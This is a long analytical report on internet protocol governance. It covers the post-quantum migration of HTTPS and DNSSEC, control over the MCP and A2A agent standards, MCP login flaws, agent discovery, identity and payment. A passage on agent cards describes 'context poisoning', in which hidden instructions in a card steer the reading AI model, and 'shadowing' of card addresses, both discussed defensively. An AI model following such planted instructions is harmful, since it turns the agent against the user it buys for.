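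In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030, and that Google aims to finish its move in 2029. Under the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), agencies must remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 31 December 2030. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods.

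The replacements have since come into question. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against NIST's standards, it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it recommends continuing the move to the replacements because a quantum computer could break today's methods much more easily. It also recommends systems that can quickly replace one method with another.

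On 2 December US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Governments and large technology companies also called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, according to SecurityWeek's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

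HTTPS is well placed to change its signature methods. The browser lists the methods it accepts and the server picks one, so a site can hold an old certificate and a new one and give each visitor whichever works. Since March 2026 new certificates have lasted at most 200 days, and software renews many of them automatically, so sites replace certificates quickly. A change also needs agreement from only a few companies. *The Era of TLS 1.3* found that a small number of organisations drove early use of that version. The main difficulty is size, since the shortest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes and a common ECDSA signature takes 64.

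DNSSEC is much harder to change because resolvers and domains do not negotiate. A domain publishes the same signatures for everyone, without knowing which methods each resolver can check. CircleID's *Preparing DNSSEC for the Post-Quantum Era*, a post from Verisign, describes changes of method as rare events that need global coordination. Verisign carried out one in 2023, when it moved .edu, .net and .com from RSA to ECDSA. Verisign's schedule allowed 18 days for each domain:

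1. On days 1 to 6, Verisign added ECDSA signatures beside the RSA ones and then published the new keys.
2. On days 7 to 12, the fingerprint in the root zone changed to match the new key.
3. On days 13 to 18, Verisign withdrew the RSA keys and then the RSA signatures.

The .com domain finished switching to ECDSA signatures for DNSSEC on 16 December 2023, 11 years after the IETF had standardised their use. Verisign had explained beforehand that resolvers without ECDSA support would ignore the signatures and still find the name. Those resolvers kept working, but their users lost DNSSEC's protection, probably without knowing it.

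Quantum-resistant signatures will strain DNSSEC more. When a DNS reply is too long for one packet, the resolver normally has to retry over TCP, which Verisign worried in 2023 that some resolvers could not do. The shortest standard SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856 bytes, more than five ordinary packets. The root is also further from quantum-resistant signatures than most websites are. ICANN's next root key, due to replace the current one in 2029, will use ECDSA, which a quantum computer could also break. If that key serves for three years, a quantum-resistant key would replace it around 2032, two years after the US government's deadline for its own agencies.

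### The price of keeping options open

Software that supports two methods needs more code and more testing, and it gives attackers more to aim at. Thaler points out that they can also choose the weaker of the two. In a downgrade attack, the attacker makes both sides use it:

1. A browser offers a server its newest version of TLS.
2. An attacker on the network interrupts the connection.
3. The browser assumes that the server is faulty and tries again with an older version.
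4. The attacker lets this attempt through and exploits a weakness in the older version.

The POODLE attack, which Google researchers published in 2014, made browsers retry failed connections using SSL 3.0, a 1996 version they had kept to support old servers. Benjamin notes that browser makers added such retries because new features failed on faulty equipment. Finding those faults early therefore also makes downgrade attacks harder.

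A technical option can remain in software after the policy behind it ends. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so software makers included deliberately weak 512-bit keys for foreign customers. The government largely lifted the restrictions in 2000, but in 2015 researchers showed that an attack called FREAK could still make many browsers and servers use such keys.

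TLS 1.3 has fewer options than earlier versions, and the server signs a record of the whole opening exchange so that the browser can detect tampering. But someone with a quantum computer could forge an ECDSA signature, and any browser that still accepted ECDSA would trust it. Adopting ML-DSA, which is designed to resist quantum computers, therefore does not protect a site from this kind of forgery until browsers stop accepting the old signatures.

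CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. A hybrid signature is larger, but a forger has to break both methods if the browser requires both. Someone still has to decide when to stop accepting the old signatures, which will cut off everyone who has not yet changed. On the web, a few browser makers can set that date. With DNSSEC, software makers can change the defaults, but each resolver's operator decides when to install them.

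## Who controls the protocols that connect AI agents

A small number of people still decide what goes into the two leading standards for AI agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent give work to another. Since August 2026 both have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the non-profit Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 to look after open standards for agents.

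### One order through both protocols

Suppose Lena runs a furniture workshop and asks her AI agent to make sure she has enough oak for next month. Her stock list is available through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents.

1. Lena's AI application asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with a list that includes check_stock, a tool that takes the name of a material.
2. The AI model picks check_stock, and the application sends the server a request with the name of the tool and the word "oak".
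3. The server looks in the database and replies that 12 boards are left.

The application sits between the model and the server, so it can ask Lena for permission before any step. Because twelve boards are not enough, Lena's agent contacts the timber yard's agent through A2A.

4. Lena's agent fetches the yard's agent card, a file in which an AI agent states what it can do and how to reach it.
5. The card mentions timber orders, so Lena's agent asks for 40 oak boards by Friday. The yard's agent opens a task and gives it a number.
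6. The yard's agent works on the task, perhaps for hours, and reports its progress. It may ask a question, such as whether Monday would do.
7. It finishes the task and returns an order confirmation.

Lena's agent never learns which model, tools or instructions the yard's agent uses. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this suits companies that want to cooperate without revealing their systems, but makes it harder to find out what went wrong and who is liable.

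Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 50 tools would take 500 separate connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 60.

OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft also back it. The project that maintains the standard counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so there are far fewer users than downloads. The project's official registry of servers held about 49,600 entries in October 2026.

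Use of A2A is harder to measure. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, though declaring support takes little effort. Huawei uses A2A to connect the assistant on its phones to agents inside other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect this way. The first stable version came out in March 2026.

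### What eight companies can decide

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) had 190 members by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). A member's influence depends on how much it pays. The table shows what the AAIF charges organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and the seats they get in return.

| Membership | Price | Governing board | Technical committee |
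|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat for all gold members together | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation's platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation named the same eight when it launched (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Its charter allows no more than eight platinum members, so a ninth company cannot buy a platinum seat. JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Huawei are gold members, and the whole gold tier shares one board seat. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists Zhong Wu of Shopify as the holder of that seat.

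The board controls the budget and considers new projects, and the technical committee sets the requirements those projects have to meet. David Nalley of AWS, who chairs the board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings and that all members can join working groups on subjects such as security and identity. But the working groups only make proposals, and the board and the technical committee decide what to do with them.

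The charter also gives some founders a veto. Bucknall and colleagues, who analysed it in October 2026, found that during a three-year "startup period" any platinum member that contributed a project can block changes to the charter, new policies, new projects and a higher limit on platinum members. Those members are Anthropic, which contributed MCP; OpenAI, which contributed a format for instructions to coding agents; and Block, which contributed an open-source agent. Google is not among them, presumably because it had given A2A to the Linux Foundation before the AAIF existed.

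Eight companies together control the foundation, though no single company does, as the foundation says. Nalley's best evidence for its neutrality is an extension that lets tools show interactive windows inside a chat. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together and released it in January 2026, and Nalley credits the foundation with making this possible. But both companies have platinum seats, so the example shows cooperation among the eight and gives little information about the influence of the other 182 members.

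### Two people with the final say on MCP

Six core maintainers steer the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification under the project's own published rules, and the foundation's committees don't write it. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and have no term limit, a role that open-source projects often call "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

The lead maintainers also control most ways of changing this arrangement. Only they can propose an amendment to the rules. It then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers, whom the lead maintainers appoint and remove, and from the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other chooses a successor. The core maintainers can step in if a lead maintainer is unable to serve, but no rule lets them remove one whose decisions they dislike.

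Soria Parra proposed the rules on succession and amendments four days before the AAIF launched (*Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, 2025). He rejected an open election as slow and potentially disruptive, and thought that letting every maintainer propose amendments could make the project unstable.

MCP's rules reserve no seats for companies, and maintainers keep their posts if they change employer. But Bucknall and colleagues found that the lead and core maintainers each work for one of the eight platinum companies. One lead maintainer chairs the foundation's technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it.

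Several companies share control of A2A through a technical steering committee, on which Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP have each held a seat. IBM gained a seat when it merged its own protocol into A2A in August 2025.

### How other projects choose and remove leaders

The IETF, which publishes the standards for TCP/IP and email, has no members and no seats for companies or governments. It fills its senior posts through a lottery:

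1. People who have taken part recently, for example by attending three of the last five meetings, can volunteer for a nominating committee.
2. The organisers draw ten of the volunteers at random. They use numbers that nobody can control, such as lottery results, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check the draw.
3. The ten serve for a year and choose people for posts on the bodies that approve standards, set the technical direction and run the organisation. Most of these posts last two years.
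4. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition against a leader, another randomly drawn committee considers it. Three-quarters of that committee must agree to remove the leader.

| Project | Who has the final say | How contributors can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Two lead maintainers | No procedure |
| PyTorch, software for building AI models | A lead maintainer | A large majority of the core maintainers can vote the leader out |
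| Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines | A seven-member steering committee | Active contributors elect its members for two-year terms |
| IETF | Leaders chosen by the randomly drawn committee | Petition, then a second random draw |

PyTorch is the most useful comparison because it also gives one person the final say. Its removal rule shows that a project can have a strong leader whom others can dismiss. Kubernetes belongs to another Linux Foundation body, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), whose board has seats for gold and silver members and for elected programmers. The CNCF also has a separate advisory body for organisations that use its software but don't sell it, which is something Visa's merchants never had.

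The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Many participants work on its standards full-time for large technology companies, although officially they take part as individuals. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study which found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 percent of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Other critics describe a confrontational culture that keeps non-profit organisations away. The lottery doesn't solve these problems, because the volunteers come from the same group.

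The IETF can also be slow. It closed its working group on email sender checks in 2004 without an agreement, and large mailbox providers later wrote the rules themselves. In December 2025, MCP's maintainers laid out a plan to replace the protocol's core, and they published the result in July 2026. An elected body might have taken much longer, which matters because a fast-growing protocol becomes harder to repair every month. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a small group may be better at making security a priority.

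This is a good argument for a small group now, but not for an unlimited term. The foundation's startup period has an end date, while MCP's rules contain none. If the project outgrows its need for speed, only the two people with the most power can propose to reduce that power. Bucknall and colleagues worry that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products, block features that would help competitors, or refuse a security measure that their employers dislike. They do not claim that anyone has abused these powers.

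People who object can start a rival version from MCP's open-source specification, but this threat is weak because the companies that could make a rival succeed already support MCP through the foundation.

### Login rules and a dispute over local servers

MCP's rules for logging in have changed several times. The first version, released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check who was connecting. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth, the system that lets people give an app access to their accounts.

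OAuth normally requires an app's developer to register it with each service by hand. This doesn't suit the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which any application may connect to any server. The March 2025 version of MCP therefore recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself when it first connects. The server then has to rely on the information the application supplies about itself. If the server's checks are poor, an attacker can register an application with a return address they control and persuade a user to approve it. The code that gives access to the user's account then goes to the attacker.

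In November 2025 MCP changed its preferred way for applications to identify themselves to services. An application now gives a web address, and the service fetches a description of the application from there. An impostor would have to control that address, so the new method makes MCP's logins depend on the DNS and on web certificates. The old method stayed as a fallback, but the July 2026 version deprecated it, meaning that new software should avoid it. It still works, and the project's policy of twelve months' notice prevents any version from dropping it before July 2027.

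Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested how well servers implemented these rules. They found 7,973 live servers, and about 41 percent of them offered their tools without any login. Another 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised the old registration method. After the researchers removed duplicates and servers they could not test, 119 remained. All 119 had at least one security flaw, and 96.6 percent had a flaw in registration.

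Zhou and colleagues' figure of 96.6 percent covers only a small group of servers, those that offered the old method and let outsiders complete a login, so it is not the share of all MCP servers with this flaw. It is strong evidence that the old method was hard to implement safely, which is why keeping it as a fallback matters. Most of the open servers they examined by hand were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

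In April 2026 the security firm OX Security objected to the way MCP starts servers on a user's own computer. The AI application runs a command from its settings, and the official development kits don't check what the command does. An attacker who can change the settings can run programs on the computer. One proposed fix would have limited applications to starting verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy and that application developers must protect them.

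Anthropic has a point, since someone who can change a user's settings can often do damage in other ways. But everyone who builds with the official kits inherits the same behaviour, so one change to the kits could have protected many people. It would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author had published a description for applications to check. The dispute resembles the one over Steven Bellovin's 1989 paper, when critics blamed Berkeley's programs, not TCP/IP, for letting machines trust a forged address.

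### What the July 2026 version broke

Until July 2026 an application had to open a session before it could use a tool. It identified itself, and the server replied with a session number that the application repeated in every later request. This was awkward for large services, which spread requests across many copies of a server, because every request in a session had to reach the same copy or the copies had to share a record of all sessions.

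The new version removed the introductory exchange and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the application's identity and abilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. An application that supports only the new version cannot connect to a server that supports only the old one. In the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) promised that such breaks would not become routine. New features will now usually start as optional extensions.

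Another change could affect who has control. Applications must now put the tool's name in a part of the request that a gateway, a machine that a company puts in front of its servers, can read without opening the rest. This makes it much easier for the gateway to allow, block or count requests by tool. QUIC's designers did the opposite and hid such fields from the machines in between. MCP requests normally travel over HTTPS, though, so only a gateway that decrypts them can read the name. Still, a company that runs gateways for others gets a place to control their requests, and its equipment could reject unfamiliar ones, as firewalls did with unfamiliar TCP traffic.

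The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud providers and toolmakers announced support within days. Most servers have been much slower to add it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, picked 1,000 servers at random from the official registry and contacted each twice, a month apart. They made one request in the new form and one in the old, without logging in.

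| Response | 24 October 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 499 | 400 |
| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among servers with an identifiable protocol version, the share that supported only the old version fell from 79.7 to 72.9 percent, partly because a single host running 46 of those servers went offline.

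The servers that Wang and colleagues could identify in both October and November are a better guide to the pace. Of the 422 that appeared to support only the old version in October, 27 had added the new one by November, 16 of them under one domain. Seventeen of the 27 had demanded a login in October when asked about the new version, so they may already have supported it. Excluding all servers that demanded a login, 10 of 386 added the new version, or 2.6 percent in a month. At that rate, half of the old servers would support the new version after a little over two years. At the higher rate of 27 in 422, it would take between ten and eleven months. These are rough estimates, because two measurements cannot establish a trend.

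At least 80 of the 499 servers with only the old version joined the registry after the new version came out. A study by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli in late August found the new version on 3 of the 188 servers it could test. According to Wang and colleagues, 581 of their 1,000 servers first appeared in the registry after that study. Even if the other 419 all had only the old version, that leaves 80 of the 499 that joined later. Some may have been running elsewhere before, but people were evidently still publishing servers that used the old version of the protocol.

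Server operators had little reason to leave the old version. The new design mainly helps services that run many copies of a server, and someone with a single small server gains almost nothing from it. Applications can also fall back to the old version, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and the specification sets no date for ending it. IPv4 has survived beside IPv6 for similar reasons.

MCP's maintainers can change the specification, but they can't make servers follow it. The makers of the most popular AI applications could, by dropping support for the old version, much as browser makers pushed sites to adopt HTTPS by showing warnings on those without it. Several of these AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, are also platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP.

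### Does AI make lock-in weaker?

The history of the internet may be a poor guide here, because agent protocols are software that people can update over the network, rival protocols have merged instead of competing for decades, and AI can now write the code needed to switch. Each of these points has some merit.

MCP replaced its connection method 20 months after its launch, while TCP/IP has kept its basic design since 1983. Even by the slower estimate, servers will adopt the new method far faster than IPv6 has spread. But software is not always updated quickly, even when it can be. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 51 Python programs, 49 of which still worked with Python 2 about eight years after Python 3 came out.

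IBM's protocol merged into A2A five months after IBM released it. This shows that a protocol with few users is easy to abandon, but not that A2A would be. The merger also left people who dislike A2A with one fewer alternative. The move to the AAIF then put the leading protocol for tools and the leading protocol for agents under the same board.

AI may also make it easier to switch between systems. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rewrote 12 features of a system that was over 20 years old and served more than 200 clients. It moved them to a modern programming language in just under five minutes each, on average. Some coding agents can also read a competitor's files. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenAI's Codex can import a user's past sessions and settings from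 Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode reads the folder where Claude Code keeps its instructions for particular tasks.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to weaken many network effects. An agent can copy a seller's listings to another marketplace, keep them up to date on both and search several marketplaces on a buyer's behalf, so a marketplace gains less from being the largest. They expect a record of past disputes, checks and outcomes to remain an advantage, because it helps people decide whom to trust and agents cannot easily produce one.

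Other work gives reasons for doubt. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves open whether AI also lowers the cost of checking software, maintaining it and handling its failures. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a new kind of dependence, "software production lock-in", in which an organisation can no longer easily write or change its software without a particular AI model and the tools around it. An organisation could then easily switch protocols, but not the AI company whose model it uses to make the switch.

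The slow move to the new version of MCP is better evidence than any of these predictions. Few server owners switched, even though they had migration notes, updated development kits and capable coding agents, so the effort of rewriting was probably not what held them back.

Cheaper rewriting may achieve little. In the example of the 100 users, if AI cut the switching cost from 2 to zero, each person would still wait for 30 others to switch, instead of 40, because most of the loss comes from leaving the larger group. Perfect AI translation between the two standards would help much more, because each user could talk to everyone whichever standard they chose. Even for the first person to switch, switching would then be worth 21.9 after subtracting the original cost of 2, compared with 19.9 for staying.

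Translation works for formats, such as the order of the fields in a message, but is much less useful for governance choices. An AI system could turn Lena's A2A order into whatever format the timber yard prefers, but it could not make the yard accept an agent the yard does not recognise. Similarly, a shop can read a Visa token but cannot match it to a card without Visa.

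## Identity, discovery and payment for AI agents: where control could settle

MCP and A2A let agents exchange requests, but they don't settle how an agent finds a shop it has never dealt with, shows whom it works for, or pays. Several groups of companies are writing rules for these steps. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds many competing approaches to identity and delegation and no clear winner. Edwards runs digital identity companies and has an interest in the outcome, but the number of rival schemes supports this finding.

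### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Omar asks his AI agent to buy a kettle for less than $60. The agent finds a small shop at kettles.example, which has its own agent for taking orders, and pays $50 with Omar's Visa card.

| Step | Who could refuse | Who could charge | Who could revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's agent searches for a shop | The search service, by leaving the shop out | The search service | The search service, by dropping the shop from its index |
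| It fetches the shop's agent card | The shop's web host | The host and the company that sold the domain | The domain's registry, by suspending the name |
| It sends the shop a signed request | The shop, or the firm that filters the shop's traffic | The filtering firm | The filtering firm, by taking the agent off its list |
| It proves that it acts for Omar | The shop | The company that issues the proof | That company, or Omar |
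| It pays | Visa or Omar's bank | Visa and the banks | Visa or Omar's bank, by cancelling the token |

Any one of these parties can stop the sale. The shop can replace its web host in an afternoon, but it could not easily replace Visa or a search service that most agents use.

### Who ranks and who removes

The simplest way for the shop to be found needs nobody's permission. Under A2A, the shop publishes its card at a fixed path on its own domain, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, so any agent that knows the name kettles.example can fetch it. This relies on the root zone and web certificates but adds no new authority. It helps only agents that already know the name. Ghumare (2026) notes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that A2A has no standard registry, so anyone running many agents has to build or buy an index.

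A group that includes Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, wants to fill this gap with the Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD). Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, a draft from May, describe how it works:

1. The shop publishes a catalogue file on its domain. The file describes its agent and can include sample requests, such as "find me an electric kettle".
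2. Search services, which the draft calls registries, collect these files from many domains.
3. Omar's agent sends a registry a request in ordinary language.
4. The registry returns matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100.
5. Omar's agent picks one and contacts it through A2A or another protocol.

Publishers don't have to register with a central directory, which the project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calls "absolute publishing sovereignty". But a published file is of little use if no agent sees it, and the same FAQ says the search service passes only the top two or three results to the AI model, to save space. If 400 shops sell a suitable kettle, the search service excludes at least 397 of them before the model compares any.

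Each registry computes its own scores and sets its own cutoff, below which entries don't appear. Bu and colleagues say that nobody should read a score as a rating of trust or safety. That rule is sensible, but it will be hard to keep when the score decides which shops an agent considers. The draft has no procedure for telling a publisher that a registry has dropped its entry, or for appeals. It defines the score as a measure of relevance, so a registry that sold higher scores would break the definition, but no outside body checks for this. Companies already sell access to agents' customers. When OpenAI launched purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed sale, though it said the fee did not affect ranking.

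Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* says, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." Microsoft expects many services, some public and some private to a company, and compares the control model to DNS, in which an organisation can manage its own names and still reach everyone else's. It acknowledges that the analogy is inexact. Domain names need one agreed list, but ARD services can legitimately give different answers to the same question, so the DNS root is a poor guide to them. A registry can add or remove an entry without the others' agreement.

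The drafters have made it fairly easy to use several registries. Omar's agent can ask a registry to search only its own index, to query other registries and merge the results, or to name other registries so that the agent can choose. The effect depends on how often people change the default. An AI application will probably come with a discovery service already chosen, just as DNS software came with the addresses of the official root servers, which few operators ever changed. GitHub's early version searches a catalogue that GitHub curates, or a customer's private one. According to *I Shipped Agentic Resource Discovery on This Site*, a site owner's account from June 2026, no public registry was yet crawling the open web, so there were no large public services whose results could be compared to find omissions.

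Agent names can also make developers dependent on a platform, though less obviously. ARD names contain a domain, so a registry can reject an impostor who claims a name under google.com but can't prove control of that domain. A developer without a domain can use someone else's. In the draft's example, Alice's weather agent has a name under Hugging Face's domain. The name is free, but if Hugging Face closes her account, she loses it and whatever reputation goes with it.

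Few people control the Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) specification. API Evangelist, a site that reviews software interfaces, found that the project's rules name its three authors as the approvers of changes, and that it has no charter, working groups or foundation. Anyone may copy the text under its open licence, according to Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) promise in the August revision, *ARD Specification*, that existing catalogue files will stay valid. After an earlier change to the prefix of every name, API Evangelist found two publishers still using the old one.

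Other designs separate registration from search. *ANS v2* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes an "Agent Name Service" in which one kind of body registers agents and publishes a sealed record of each event. Independent search services then compete to index the agents. If one index dropped the shop, it could still prove to the others that its registration was valid. AGNTCY (2026), a project for connecting agents, offers a directory that would sit beneath ARD and pass queries between organisations.

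### What a signature proves

Omar's agent now has the shop's card, which gives the address for orders. Ghumare describes two attacks on cards. In "shadowing", a criminal copies a trusted card and changes only that address. In "context poisoning", the card's description contains hidden instructions that Omar's agent may follow when its AI model reads them.

A2A's answer since 2025 has been a signature on the card:

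1. The shop's software rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that everyone starts from identical text.
2. It signs the result and attaches the signature, with a label for the key and an address where anyone can fetch the public half.
3. Omar's agent fetches the card, rewrites it in the same way, fetches the key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of that key published exactly this card, not that the holder runs an honest shop or even the shop Omar had in mind. A criminal can sign a false card and point to a key of their own, and the check will pass, just as scam.example can put a valid DKIM signature on an email that names a bank. Omar's agent stops shadowing only if it also requires a key that belongs to kettles.example. Ghumare therefore advises developers to verify the signature first and then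 decide separately whether to deal with the organisation behind it. Even then, signing doesn't protect against hidden instructions that the shop itself wrote.

The shop has the opposite problem, since it needs to know who is ordering. Four families of scheme offer part of an answer.

| Scheme | What a valid check shows | Who can withdraw it | Main gap between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on a domain, as with signed cards | The holder of the domain's key signed this | The key's owner, or whoever can suspend the domain | No evidence of good conduct |
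| Company login systems (OAuth, SPIFFE) | A company admitted this agent and gave it certain permissions | That company | The shop must already accept that company's logins |
| Decentralised identifiers | The agent holds the key behind an identifier | Depends on the type of identifier | Somebody still has to vouch for the holder |
| Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth) | The request came from the holder of a key at a given web address | Whoever controls the address | No evidence of whom the agent acts for |

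SPIFFE gives each program inside an organisation its own identity, usually with certificates that last hours or less. MCP uses OAuth for logins. Both SPIFFE and OAuth work well when one company runs the agents and the systems they use.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made decentralised identifiers a standard in 2022. Their holders can prove control with a key and need no central registrar. The W3C's companion standard, verifiable credentials, lets an issuer sign a claim such as "this agent may spend up to $60 for Omar", which the agent can show to anyone. But one popular type of decentralised identifier, did:web, publishes the public key on an ordinary domain, so it still depends on the DNS. A shop that accepts credentials also has to choose which issuers to trust, as browser makers do with certificate authorities.

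According to Edwards, Web Bot Auth is the most used of the new schemes, measured by software downloads. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), for an IETF working group.

1. The operator of Omar's agent publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address.
3. The shop's website, or a firm in front of it, fetches the key and checks the signature.
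4. The shop applies its own policy to that address.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon an address with a bad record and start another. The scheme serves honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

In its minimal form, the signature covers the name of the site but not the content of the request. Someone who captures one request could therefore attach the same signature to a different order at the same shop until it expires, which the draft recommends should be within 24 hours. Agents can sign more of the request, including a digest of its content. The draft does not require this because most automated traffic only reads pages, but it should require it for purchases.

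Large companies began using the scheme before the IETF finished it. Elimelech (2026), in *web-bot-auth*, reported in March that OpenAI signed the requests of its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel checked signatures. The working group's *DRAFT Charter* set April 2026 as the target for submitting a finished specification, but the text was still a draft in September. Earlier versions sent the agent's address in a simpler format that some software still uses, so the draft lets sites accept both formats. DMARC also spread through large companies first and reached the IETF's standards track years later.

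### What NIST has covered so far

None of these schemes alone lets the shop's agent verify that Omar authorised a purchase. NIST began consulting on such questions in February 2026, when it also started an initiative to encourage industry-led standards for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

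In August, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, drew on those responses to argue that companies are repeating old mistakes in their hurry to deploy agents. People hand their passwords to agents, developers give agents permanent keys that work for anyone who steals them, and systems ask for human approval so often that people click "allow" without reading. In the example, if Omar gave his agent his shop password, the shop could not tell the agent from Omar, and he could not cut off the agent without changing the password.

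Fisher and Galluzzo want agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. They recommend narrow permissions that expire quickly, and tokens that work only for the holder of a matching key. For companies, they think standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE already provide most of the foundation. They are less confident about consumers, because a shop has little or no control over its customers' agents. They conclude that the secure way to use an agent must also be the easy way, or people will keep sharing passwords.

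In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, appeared in October. Fisher and Galluzzo had said the series would turn to the principles behind durable identity and authorisation for agents.

The project's most important limit is its scope. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. To the shop, Omar's agent is such an agent. Even within the US government, agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identities, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). It is therefore mainly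 companies that are settling how agents identify themselves to strangers, and some already use payment to do it.

### Who has to approve the payment

A2A does not handle payment. Google announced a separate standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, with support from more than 60 companies. Its main idea is the mandate, a permission that the customer signs. In the version announced then, Omar's purchase could go like this:

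1. The shop's agent prepares a cart with one kettle at $50 and signs it, which commits the shop to the price.
2. Omar sees the cart on his phone and approves it. His phone signs it with a key stored on the device.
3. His agent passes the signed cart to the shop, with proof of a way to pay.
4. Visa and Omar's bank receive a shorter signed record, which tells them that an agent took part and whether Omar was present.

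If Omar doesn't want to approve the cart himself, he can sign his instructions beforehand, including the price limit and an expiry time. If the agent then buys a $90 kettle, the record shows that it exceeded his permission. Omar has a weaker complaint about an ugly $50 kettle, because the record shows that the agent stayed within his limits.

The mandate is good evidence of what Omar agreed to, but no bank has to accept it. The shop also has to decide whether to trust the agent that presents it. AP2's designers expected participants to keep curated lists of approved agents at first, which would let whoever controls a list refuse agents even though the protocol is open. They hoped for more automatic methods later.

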